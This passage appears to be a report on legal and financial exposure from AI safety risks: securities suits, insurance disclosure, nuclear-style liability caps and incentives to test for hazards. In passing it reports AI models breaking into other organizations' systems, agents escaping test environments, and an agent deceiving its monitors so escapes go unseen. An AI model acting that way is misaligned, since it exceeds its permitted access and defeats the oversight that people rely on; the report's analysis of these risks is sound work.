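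The largest known settlement also came from a suit about safety. In April 2022, a self-driving truck made by TuSimple veered across an Arizona highway and hit a barrier. Investors alleged that the company had overstated its commitment to safety and rushed its testing. TuSimple settled for $189 million, according to Shah, Riper and Nasta in *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*. That was more than 70 percent of the total from the eight AI settlements they found; the median was about $4 million. Investors had also accused TuSimple of concealing dealings with a related company, so the settlement does not show how much the safety claim alone was worth.

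Lawyers disagree about how often judges dismiss AI suits. Three plaintiffs' lawyers, writing for Bloomberg Government, say judges dismiss them less often than other securities suits. The Law360 article on dismissals found that the judge dismissed at least part of the case in all nine rulings it examined.

These claims are compatible, because a suit can lose some of its allegations and still continue. The evidence for a lower dismissal rate is thin. Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026) reports that judges dismissed 38 percent of the AI suits filed in 2021 and 33 percent of those filed in 2022, compared with 56 and 51 percent of other suits. Cornerstone counted only eight AI suits in 2021 and six in 2022, so these percentages represent about five dismissals in total. Cooley adds that the dismissal rate for AI cases has since risen. In April 2026, a New Jersey judge dismissed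 a suit accusing Innodata, a data company, of exaggerating its AI expertise. The investor had not adequately alleged falsity, scienter or loss causation, according to *Judge* (Mealey's, 2026).

### No known shareholder suit over a 2026 safety incident

No shareholder class action over an AI safety incident in 2026 appears to have been filed so far. Investors have brought large cases over other AI issues. *Microsoft sued by shareholders over Azure slowdown and AI spending* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Michigan pension fund accuses Microsoft of hiding slower cloud growth and rising AI costs before its market value fell by $357 billion.

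A suit against Alphabet comes closer, because it concerns the results of training an AI model. Glancy Law's *Alphabet Inc* (2026), an announcement by a plaintiffs' firm, says the company failed to disclose disappointing results for Gemini 3.5 Pro and the delay that followed. Alphabet's shares fell 4.4 percent in July, when Bloomberg reported the problem, and more than 12 percent in October, after the company reported lower search revenue than analysts had expected. Investors can connect the first fall to the training results fairly easily, but for the second they also allege that Alphabet hid how little it earned from AI-powered searches. If a developer hid a failed safety test and then announced it alongside poor sales, its investors would have to separate the test's effect on the share price from the effect of the sales.

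The lack of safety suits may have more to do with who owns the developers than with how serious the incidents were. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a public exchange, so its investors could not point to a daily price or use the presumption of reliance from *Basic*. Each would probably have to prove that they relied on a particular statement. Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 19, and it had disclosed its models' break-ins before then. Its shareholders would need to find something important that it left out and show that their shares fell when the truth emerged.

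## How do investors and insurers price a liability risk they cannot see?

Shareholders can lose at most what they invested in a company. If an accident leaves the company owing more than it owns, it goes bankrupt, and the victims go without the rest of their compensation unless a government pays it. To price liability, an investor would take the smaller of the damages the company would owe (D) and the value of the company (V) for each possible outcome. Shareholders' expected loss is the average of these smaller amounts, weighted by probability, or E[min(D, V)].

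Suppose an AI developer would be worth $1 trillion if it could never cause an accident. Investors see a 2 percent chance of an accident with $200 billion in damages. The company could pay that, so its shareholders' expected loss is $4 billion. Investors also see a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe with $10 trillion in damages. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $50 billion, but shareholders can lose only the company's $1 trillion, so it adds just $5 billion to their expected loss. Other people bear the remaining $45 billion. With a total expected loss to shareholders of $9 billion, the company's shares should together sell for $991 billion.

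Suppose the company's tests convince its managers that the chance of the catastrophe is 2 percent, and they tell nobody. The shares are really worth $976 billion, so investors are overpaying by $15 billion, or about 1.5 percent.

| | Accident | Catastrophe, as investors see it | Catastrophe, as managers see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Damages | $200 billion | $10 trillion | $10 trillion |
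| Expected harm | $4 billion | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| Shareholders' expected loss | $4 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| Other people's expected loss | None | $45 billion | $180 billion |

Given what the managers know, the expected loss to other people is $135 billion above the public estimate, a gap nine times as large as the one for shareholders. Once damages exceed the value of the company, any further increase has no effect on the share price, so shareholders would lose the same amount even if the damages were $100 trillion.

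Real cases would differ from this example. Much of a technology company's value is expected future profit, which a disaster could wipe out, leaving victims with far less than $1 trillion to claim. Courts also award damages for only part of the harm. But shareholders can lose more than the damages if customers leave or governments restrict the product. And because a $10 trillion disaster would also hurt most of an investor's other holdings, investors might want a discount of more than $5 billion.

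Investors would not find these probabilities in the company's accounts. Under US accounting rules, a company records a liability for a lawsuit only if a loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. If nobody has made a claim yet, the company generally doesn't have to disclose a potential claim unless one is probable. A 2 percent chance of ruin is well below that threshold, so investors have to rely on risk factors, news reports and their own guesses.

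### How share prices react to bad news about products

Economists usually measure such reactions with an event study, which compares a share's return when news breaks with the return they would have expected given the market's movement. Bhagat, Bizjak and Coles, in *The Shareholder Wealth Implications of Corporate Lawsuits* (1998), found that companies lost an average of 1.46 percent of their value when they faced a new product-liability suit, compared with 0.16 percent for a breach-of-contract suit. A fall of 1.46 percent would cost the $1 trillion developer nearly $15 billion, about the same as the overpricing in the example.

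Results for other kinds of news are mixed. Jarrell and Peltzman, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), studied car recalls from 1967 to 1981 and drug recalls from 1974 to 1982. They concluded that shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of the recalls, and that competitors' shares fell too. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the car recalls in 1988 and found little evidence of either effect. Garber and Adams (1998) found that jury verdicts against carmakers had little effect on share prices or sales. The verdicts may still have been costly, because an event study detects only the effect of unexpected news, and investors may have expected the verdicts since the suits began.

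After very large accidents, investors can overestimate the cost. BP lost about $100 billion, roughly half its market value, in the two months after the Deepwater Horizon spill began in April 2010. By 2018 the company put the total cost at about $65 billion, spread over many years. But in June 2010 nobody knew when the oil would stop, and BP had suspended its dividend.

These studies show what happens once investors learn of a problem. Researchers have also studied the risk factors that companies disclose, to see whether a warning alone affects investors. Kravet and Muslu (2013) examined annual reports from 1994 to 2007 and found that shares became more volatile after companies added language about risk. Investors may have learned something from the added language, or companies in trouble may just write more about risk. Bao and Datta (2014) used software to sort the risk factors in annual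 reports from 2006 to 2010 into 30 types. About two-thirds of the types had no detectable effect on volatility. Three types increased it. Five reduced it, perhaps because they settled doubts that investors already had.

Investors may also read too little of what companies disclose. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared each company's US filings from 1995 to 2014 with its previous ones. Share prices barely moved when a company changed its wording, but the shares tended to do badly over the following months. Buying shares in companies whose reports had changed little and betting against those whose reports had changed a lot earned up to 1.88 percent a month. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Investors who now use AI to compare filings may have removed some of that profit.

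This suggests that Anthropic's first annual report, due in 2027, may be the most useful document. Investors could then see, for example, whether the company still says that four of its models broke into other organizations' systems or gives a higher number.

### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, more than three weeks after it published its warning about catastrophic and existential risk. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Strong demand let the banks set the price above the $70 to $78 they had first proposed, according to Phillips' *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company* (2026).

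The price then swung widely:

| Date (2026) | Price | Compared with the $83 offering price |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| November 20, during trading | About $86 | +4% |
| November 25, low | $73.85 | −11% |
| December 3, close | $121.04 | +46% |

The first day's prices come from *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (EconoTimes, 2026), and the next day's come from *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (Nolan, 2026). The last two prices come from *Anthropic上演大反转* (快科技, a Chinese technology news site, 2026).

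The 17 percent first-day gain is very weak evidence of how investors judged the warning. They could read it from October 26, so the $83 price should already have reflected it. Banks also tend to price new shares low enough to make a first-day gain likely. By Jay Ritter's count, the average first-day gain in US offerings since 1980 has been about 19 percent.

Other news also affected the price. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3 percent that day, and *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions investors' worries about data-center debt and the recent resignation of Nvidia's chief executive. 快科技 partly attributes the later swings to the small number of tradable shares. At the $1.3 trillion valuation Tangermann gives, the offering was only about 7 percent of the company. The rebound also coincided with news that Anthropic and other companies were supporting new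 US encryption standards.

The shares rose 64 percent between November 25 and December 3. Investors' view of catastrophic risk can hardly have changed that much in eight days. The 1.5 percent overpricing in the earlier example would be less than $2 on a $121 share, too small to detect among price movements of this size.

Early share prices are also a poor guide to later ones. Phillips found that five of the six biggest technology IPOs from Facebook's onward were trading below their first-day close six months later.

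Shareholders who think Anthropic is taking too much risk can do little except sell. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by its founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. Investors may pay less for shares that carry so little control, or more if they have confidence in the founders and the trust. Either would make it even harder to isolate the safety warning's effect on the share price.

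### Why share prices cannot reveal extinction risk

If AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares would be worthless, but so would gold, government bonds and shares in a supermarket. Since no portfolio pays out in that event, an investor who fears it has little reason to sell Anthropic in particular. The State of AI similarly describes the extinction scenario in Hubinger's estimate as one in which "the portfolio is not the thing at risk".

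The share price could rise as the danger grows. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't, and the chance of extinction is 10 percent. The average payoff is $90. Investors then see a new model and conclude that AI is more powerful than they thought. They now expect the share to be worth $150 if humanity survives, but put the chance of extinction at 20 percent. The average payoff is now $120, so a buyer would pay more even though the risk has doubled.

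Fear of extinction should affect how much people save more than which shares they buy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2023) that people who expected to die soon would spend more now, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. A 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years is roughly 1 percent a year, which in a simple model would add about one percentage point to long-term rates.

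The evidence so far does not show such an increase. Andrews and Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), studied US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Investors may have become less worried about extinction, or they may have expected slower economic growth or seen less chance of extreme abundance. Interest rates also depend on inflation and government borrowing, so they are a very rough measure of fear.

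Share prices are more informative about disasters that most investors would survive. An investor who expected a $200 billion accident at one developer could buy another developer's shares instead. But if the loss exceeded the company's value, its share price would still reflect only the part that shareholders would bear.

### What a company must tell its insurer

Insurers have an advantage over ordinary shareholders because they can ask questions before they accept a risk. They commonly ask applicants for professional liability insurance, or for the directors' and officers' insurance that covers shareholder suits, whether anyone at the company knows of facts that could lead to a claim. Cyber insurers ask about particular safeguards. An AI developer might have to list incidents in which its agents escaped a test environment, or state that all its agents are monitored.

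If an answer on an insurance application is false and material, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy, which cancels it from the start. California's Insurance Code allows this even if the company concealed a material fact unintentionally, though some other states make rescission harder. In 2022 Travelers sued to rescind a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had said it protected its servers with multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that the manufacturer had used it only on its firewall. Within weeks, the two sides agreed to rescind the policy. A developer that wrongly told its insurer that it monitored all its AI agents would run a similar risk.

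The standard US general liability policy, which covers injuries and property damage, does not cover an injury that the company knew about before the policy began. Knowing about a danger is not enough to trigger this exclusion, so the developer in the earlier example, whose chatbot encouraged self-harm in 4 of 10,000 test conversations, could still buy cover if it knew of no injured user.

Courts differ on how much a company can know about a risk and still insure against it. In *Montrose Chemical v. Admiral Insurance* (1995), a manufacturer of the pesticide DDT had bought insurance after the federal government told the company it might have to pay to clean up a contaminated site. The California Supreme Court held that the risk was still insurable because the company's liability remained uncertain. The Illinois Supreme Court took a stricter view in *Outboard Marine v. Liberty Mutual* (1992),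 asking whether the company knew, or had reason to know, of a substantial probability of loss when it bought the policy.

Professional policies often contain a broader prior-knowledge exclusion. It removes cover for claims arising from facts the company knew before a certain date, if a reasonable person would have expected those facts to lead to a claim. The 4-in-10,000 result could well meet that test.

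| What the developer knew when it bought insurance | Main threat to its cover |
|---|---|
| The chatbot had already injured a user | The known-loss rule |
| Tests had found the failure, but nobody knew of an injury | A prior-knowledge exclusion, or rescission if the company gave a false answer about the tests |
| Staff suspected the failure | The same, if the suspicion was specific enough to make a claim foreseeable |
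| Nobody knew or suspected anything | An exclusion for AI |

Cover can also depend on who knew that the insurer was given false information. Many directors' policies protect directors who were unaware that a colleague had given it, but the company itself may lose its cover.

### Claims that insurers will not pay

Allegations that a company acted deliberately can help plaintiffs win damages but reduce the insurance available to pay them. General liability policies cover accidents. In *Travelers v. Actavis* (2017), a California appeals court ruled that insurers did not have to defend opioid makers against lawsuits by local governments over an allegedly deceptive marketing campaign. The alleged conduct was deliberate, and the court did not consider addiction an unexpected or unforeseen result of increased opioid use. An insurer could use the same argument if a family alleged that an AI developer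 had deliberately released a chatbot it knew to be dangerous. The family might therefore prefer to include a claim for ordinary negligence, which insurance is more likely to cover.

Insurance may not cover punitive damages. California and New York do not let companies insure against them, because the punishment would fall on the insurer. In one California case, an insurer refused to settle a lawsuit against a windshield company, and a jury later ordered the company to pay $1 million in punitive damages. The company tried to recover the money from the insurer, but the California Supreme Court rejected its claim in *PPG Industries v. Transamerica* (1999). Delaware and many other states do allow such insurance, and some large companies buy it from insurers in Bermuda. If a chatbot case ended with $10 million in compensation and $90 million in punitive damages, a developer subject to California's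 rule would have to pay the $90 million itself.

Since 2025, insurers have also introduced exclusions for AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted one that removes cover from professional and directors' policies for claims connected with any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, effective in January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to apply them at that time.

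These exclusions can affect developers even when they appear in someone else's policy. If a hotel's insurer won't pay for damage done by an AI agent, the hotel has more reason to demand that the developer promise to cover it. Anthropic has already made some unlimited promises of this kind. According to Sellers, it also reported that its directors' and officers' insurance was becoming more expensive.

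Some insurers, however, do cover AI risks. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI performance since 2018, and in 2025 the startup Armilla began offering AI liability insurance backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Such policies are useful for a business whose chatbot gives customers wrong prices, but their payout limits are tiny compared with the losses from a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the amount was much lower. A $300 million payout would cover 0.15 percent of the losses from the $200 billion accident.

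### One flaw, ten thousand claims

Insurers can pay for frequent accidents because most customers do not have one at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $10 million because of an AI agent. It should expect about 100 claims a year, costing $1 billion in total. If the accidents are independent, the total will usually be within about $200 million of that and will rarely exceed $1.3 billion.

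But suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and the danger is a flaw that affects them all at once. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $100 billion in the other. The average cost is still $1 billion a year, but an insurer with only $1.3 billion could pay little more than 1 percent of the claims.

Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, said in the Financial Times in November 2025 that the insurance industry could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a single AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once.

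Liability risk is even harder to price when the developer has undisclosed test results. If an insurer sells $1 billion of cover against an event it thinks has a 0.5 percent chance, it might charge $5 million plus a margin. If the developer knows the chance is 2 percent, the cover is worth $20 million, so the developer has good reason to buy as much as it can. Insurers who suspect this will ask more questions, raise the price for everyone or refuse to sell.

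### How the United States insured nuclear power

The US government faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when it wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. A government study in 1957 estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers pooled their money but could offer only $60 million in coverage. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that year, committed the government to pay up to another $500 million and limited total liability to $560 million.

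Operators have since taken over most of the government's share, with $500 million of private insurance at each site and contributions of up to about $158 million per reactor. The Supreme Court upheld the limit on liability in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, so the accident never drew on the upper layers of coverage.

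A company may be unable to pay even when the law sets no limit on its liability. Japan made nuclear operators' liability unlimited but required them to arrange only 120 billion yen in financial security for a large plant. Compensation for the Fukushima disaster has exceeded 10 trillion yen, and Tokyo Electric Power survived only because the government supported it.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting the American nuclear liability system to AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable, meaning without proof of negligence, for events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Their liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer and not against its suppliers or customers. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to buy insurance. What the company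 knew would then matter less in court, but it could greatly affect the price of its insurance.

Trout defends the limit by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what companies pay. A legal limit set well above what a developer could afford, together with compulsory insurance, would give victims more than they would get otherwise. Trout also doubts that a limit much above $200 billion would make developers more careful.

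The growth of AI companies has complicated this argument. A $200 billion limit would be only a fifth of the value of the $1 trillion developer in the earlier example. With a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe, the limit would cut shareholders' expected loss from $5 billion to $1 billion, before the cost of insurance. The company might be worth much less after a disaster, so a guaranteed $200 billion could still be better for victims than a claim against what was left. But a limit that seemed generous in 2024 could now protect shareholders as well as victims.

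### Can insurers price frontier AI?

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Trout expects them to estimate the risk from its causes instead, as nuclear insurers did. An engineer can estimate how often a pump fails and how often its backup fails at the same time, then combine these to get the chance of a meltdown. An AI insurer might combine how often an agent escapes its test environment, how often monitoring misses the escape, and how often the agent then reaches a critical system. If those rates were 1 in 100, 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000, the chance of all three happening would be 1 in 5 million for each test.

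This calculation multiplies the rates, which is valid only if each rate takes the earlier failures into account. If an agent that can escape is also good at deceiving monitors, the monitoring might miss half of the escapes rather than 1 in 50, and the overall chance would be 25 times as high. Developers also understand their models' capabilities less well than engineers understand a pump's, and are often surprised by what the models can do.

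Nuclear risk has been hard to price even after decades of operation. The Price-Anderson Act's limit on liability works as a subsidy, because operators don't pay to insure against losses above it. Dubin and Rothwell, in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990), valued the subsidy at about $22 million a year for each reactor under the rules then in force. The Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. The first estimate is more than 35 times the second, though they cover different periods and use different methods.

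Competition can also push prices too low. Suppose three insurers estimate the annual cost of covering a developer at $40 million, $100 million and $160 million, and the middle figure is correct. The developer buys from the first insurer because it charges the least, and that insurer loses money on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. Trout thinks it affects AI developers too, since those that most underestimate the danger may grow fastest.

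Trout (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025) favors a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. It would cover a few large developers for catastrophic risks only. The law would require them to buy this insurance and would not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owned to meet the requirement. With no competitors to undercut it, the insurer could charge for uncertainty, inspect developers and pay for safety research. Trout does not expect insurers to do this unless lawmakers intervene.

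American nuclear operators own a mutual insurer called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body that inspects their plants. In one case that Trout describes, a utility's managers ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took the unusual step of sharing them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. A mutual insurer for AI developers with similar powers could learn about dangers that a developer had not disclosed to the public.

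It may not work as well for AI. Trout acknowledges that critics can point to insurers that charged too little to win customers, or that encouraged customers to hide information and treat compliance as a formality. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that experience with cyber insurance shows the limits of relying on insurers to make AI safe. A single insurer would avoid price competition, but if it were a mutual, its owners would be the companies it had to inspect, and they might all prefer low premiums and lenient rules. Compulsory insurance would stop safer developers from dropping out, but the insurer would still have to work out which developers were dangerous.

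Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though the 2025 paper states that the company did not fund the research. The proposal is more convincing about who should pay than about whether anyone can calculate the right premium. Insurers might not need an accurate premium if the government covered the largest losses. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress responded in 2002 with a law that requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism coverage and has the government share losses from large attacks. The program now covers up to $100 billion a year in total, which is 1 percent of the damage in the $10 trillion catastrophe.

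## Does liability for known risks discourage companies from looking for them?

If a company has to pay only for harm from dangers it knew about, it can save money by not looking for them. Suppose an AI developer can test a new agent for a hazard before release. The test costs $5 million, and there is a 20 percent chance the hazard exists. If it does, fixing it would cost $60 million, and leaving it unfixed would cause $500 million of harm.

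Testing costs the developer $17 million on average: $5 million for the test, plus a 20 percent chance of spending $60 million on the fix. If it were liable only for known hazards, not testing would cost it nothing, so a developer that cared only about money would not test. If it had to pay for all harm, not testing would cost an average of $100 million, so the same developer would test.

US product liability law mostly falls between these extremes, because a company is usually liable for dangers it should have known about. A company that avoids looking for dangers is therefore betting that plaintiffs can't prove it should have known about them.

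| What the developer has to pay for | Average cost of not testing | Average cost of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Known hazards only | $0 | $17 million |
| All harm | $100 million | $17 million |
| Hazards it knew of or should have found, if plaintiffs can prove the latter half the time | $50 million | $17 million |
| The same, if plaintiffs can prove it one time in ten | $10 million | $17 million |
| All harm, but only one victim in ten recovers anything | $10 million | $15 million |

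Skipping the test saves the developer money only if it expects to pay for less than 17 percent of the harm. In the last row, the developer would pay only $50 million in damages for a known hazard, so it would not buy the $60 million fix even if it ran the test.

The worry is more serious where the law requires actual knowledge, as it does for punitive damages in California. Suppose the developer runs the test, finds the hazard and pays for a fix that prevents only 80 percent of the harm. If the company pays for the remaining $100 million in harm, testing costs an average of $37 million and is still worthwhile. But if juries see the test result and add $400 million in punitive damages, four times the remaining harm, the average cost rises to $117 million, and not testing is cheaper again. A company that fixed most of a problem has a good defense against punitive damages, but its lawyers may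 not want to depend on a jury accepting it.

### The economics of not knowing

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, modeled a company that does not know whether its activity is dangerous but can find out for a fixed cost. The company cares only about its average costs and has no insurance. Under strict liability, it has the right incentive both to investigate and to take precautions, because it pays for all the harm it causes.

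Goeschl and Pfrommer explain in *Learning by Negligence* (2015) that only some forms of negligence liability give companies the right incentive to look for risks. It works if courts expect the precautions that would have been sensible after the right amount of research, or if a company is liable for doing too little research as well as for taking too little care. It fails if courts judge the company by what it actually knew, because ignorance then lowers the standard. It also fails if they judge the company by the true danger, which may become clear only in hindsight.

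Even under strict liability, insurance can discourage people from investigating risks. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) assumes that people dislike risk and can buy full insurance at a fair price. Someone who has not investigated pays a premium based on the average danger. Investigating would help them choose better precautions, but it might also show that their activity is unusually dangerous and costs more to insure, so a cautious person might prefer not to find out. This probably matters less for a large AI developer, because its shareholders can spread their risk across many companies and it cannot buy full insurance anyway.

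A company that has tested its product must also decide whether to tell customers what it found. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares a rule that requires companies to disclose what they learn with one that lets them stay silent. In the paper's model, each company makes a different product and can prove a good test result to customers. Customers know the products' average danger but can't tell whether a silent company has run a test.

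If companies face no liability and can choose what to disclose, they will publish good test results and hide bad ones. Customers become suspicious of silence, but they cannot treat it as an admission because some silent companies have no results. Being able to hide bad results makes testing more profitable, so more companies test.

In a simple example, an app costs nothing to produce, and 100 potential customers value it at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100. It is equally likely to be harmless or to do $40 of harm to each user. If nobody has tested it, customers expect $20 of harm, and the company's maximum profit is $1,600, from selling 40 copies at $40 each. The maximum would be $2,500 if customers knew the app was harmless and $900 if they knew it was harmful. A company that must publish its result therefore earns an average of $1,700 after testing, so the test is worth only $100 to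 it.

If companies can hide bad results and a third of them test, one in five companies that disclose no result is hiding a bad one. Customers therefore expect $24 of harm from a silent company, which earns $1,444. Testing gives a company an even chance of earning $2,500 instead, so the test is worth $528.

Polinsky and Shavell show that, with demand like this, a company that must publish the result receives half of the test's potential value to society. Here that value is $200, so the company would receive $100. A test costing $150 would be worth running for society, but only a company that could hide the result would run it. That company would also pay $400 for the same test, more than the information is worth, and customers would see the result only half the time. Either rule can therefore be better overall, and the model gives no simple way to tell which.

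Liability can change this result, but in the model a negligence rule does not, because companies take the required care in making the product and never have to pay. Under strict liability, the two disclosure rules have the same effect, because customers expect full compensation and do not need to know how dangerous the product is. If users can also protect themselves, a strictly liable company has a reason to publish even bad results, so that users take sensible precautions. But the assumption of full compensation is unrealistic for a death, and even more so for a catastrophe.

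### Evidence from drugs, chemicals and cars

Drug companies have behaved much as the disclosure model predicts. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues checked how medical journals had reported 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the other 36, 22 were not published, and 11 were published in a way that the researchers thought made the results look positive. These trials mainly measured whether the drugs worked, rather than whether they were safe. The comparison also cannot show whether compulsory publication would have reduced testing, because companies need trials to get a drug approved.

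The chemical industry provides better evidence about companies' decisions to test. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals then in commerce. Wagner blamed this partly on the rule that a plaintiff must prove a chemical caused the illness. A manufacturer that does no research usually avoids liability, because few others will do it. Doing the research may create evidence for plaintiffs, and courts do not reliably protect a manufacturer even if its testing was exemplary.

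The 80 percent figure is old, and it does not show how much of the gap liability caused, because testing is also expensive and US regulators had required little of it. Wagner also limits her argument to diseases that appear long after exposure and have many possible causes. When an AI agent deletes a company's files, the cause is much easier to trace, and outsiders can test a public model without the developer's help. Her argument fits slower harms better, such as a chatbot's effect on users' mental health over several years.

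Fear of lawsuits can leave a company with poor records of a danger its staff have already noticed, which makes the danger harder to fix. In a 2008 training presentation, the carmaker General Motors told employees to avoid 69 words and phrases, including "deathtrap", and to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". After the company's faulty ignition switches came to light in 2014, a lawyer it had hired to investigate reported that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. The investigation did not identify any lawyer who had told employees not to take notes.

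No study appears to have measured how liability affects testing by AI developers. Developers have other reasons to test, since they need to know what a model can do before they can sell it. Liability is more likely to affect optional tests, such as a search for rare harms that no customer has asked about.

### Making ignorance more expensive

Tort law already addresses this problem through constructive knowledge, which treats a company as knowing what it should have known. But plaintiffs have to show what a reasonable test would have found, and hindsight can make a hazard look easier to find than it was. Goeschl and Pfrommer cite a 1998 model by Omri Ben-Shahar in which companies could take too much or too little care, whether courts judged a design by later knowledge or by the state of the art when the product was sold.

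Strict liability avoids the argument about what the company should have known. But it works badly if victims do not sue or the company cannot pay, as Shavell (1984) points out in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. It can also distort testing for hazards that nobody could have discovered before some customers were hurt. Lee finds in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* that a strictly liable seller may test too much in secret, so that it can withdraw or try to fix a harmful product before the public notices. It may also test too little, for fear that a whistleblower will leak a bad result. In that model, damages remove both problems only if courts make them punitive and tailor them to events. Immunity for unknowable harm is simpler, but it leaves the first victims without compensation.

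Some dangers also show up only after a product is widely used. Goeschl and Pfrommer cite a study finding that more than half of FDA-approved drugs turned out to have serious side effects that earlier trials had missed. If strict liability keeps companies from releasing a product, nobody learns how dangerous it is. In Goeschl and Pfrommer's model, a carefully chosen negligence standard can do better, because some companies will use the technology and everyone can learn from the results. Learning from use may be acceptable for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad financial advice, but it is a poor way to discover a hazard that could kill thousands of people the first time it appears.

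Governments can instead require particular tests, but they may choose the wrong ones. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and did not require tests of how long the brake cables would last. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but did not have to test whether the smoke was toxic. An AI rule could have similar gaps within months, as developers give their models new abilities. Shavell concludes that combining regulation with liability is generally best. A developer would then have to run the required tests and could still be liable for a hazard those tests did not cover.

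### Making knowledge safer

Another approach is to reward companies that look for hazards. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi, 2020) shows that what a company pays after an accident can depend on the evidence it gathered beforehand, without requiring it to report its suspicions in advance. A legislature could apply this by reducing damages for a developer that had tested thoroughly. In the model, companies that think their product is riskier investigate more, but still less than would be best for society.

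A safe harbor goes further by protecting companies that meet certain conditions from some kinds of lawsuit. Under Ball's proposal, AI developers could volunteer for oversight by government-authorized private bodies. Developers that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models. They could still face other claims, such as those under consumer-protection statutes. Several private bodies would compete, and Ball hopes this would produce better methods than a single regulator could.

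Competition could also lead developers to choose the most lenient body, although the proposal includes safeguards against this. Victims of misuse would lose a claim against the developer even if its testing had missed something obvious. The protection covers only misuse by customers, so it would not reassure a developer worried about its own agents escaping from a test.

Lawmakers could also keep incident reports out of court. Congress did this for road safety, because states were reluctant to list dangerous roads for a federal program if injured drivers could use the lists to sue. The US Supreme Court upheld the protection in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), a case about a woman killed at an intersection that the county had already asked for federal money to improve. But the law did not protect records that another agency, such as the police, had collected for its own purposes. A 2005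 law gives similar protection to reports that hospitals send to patient-safety organizations, but not to patients' ordinary medical records.

The new state AI laws contain no such protection. A narrow one would stop plaintiffs from using the report but not from obtaining the logs and test results behind it. That might encourage prompt reporting but would do little to encourage testing. A broad protection would do more to encourage testing, but a developer could keep its most damaging findings from victims by sending them to the state.

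Companies may also underestimate how much good records help them. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's legal exposure because it shows that the developer took reasonable care. They expect courts to treat voluntary standards as evidence of what is reasonable, particularly if a company has publicly promised to follow them. For example, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests having a plan to halt an AI system that poses unacceptable risks. A developer that has warned of catastrophe and promised to follow this guidance, but has no such plan, could have trouble defending itself.

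The evidence comes mainly from other industries. Research involving judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry concluded that good governance records can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to obtain. In healthcare, poor information about how an AI system works can make it hard to tell whether the doctor or the software was at fault.

Kierans and colleagues do not measure how much money documentation saves, but the argument is convincing for a developer that finds a hazard and deals with it. In the earlier example of the partial fix, the developer's best defense against punitive damages would be its record of spending $60 million to prevent most of the harm. Documentation of the hazard would hurt a company that found it and did nothing. That is fair, but such a company may expect this and keep fewer records.

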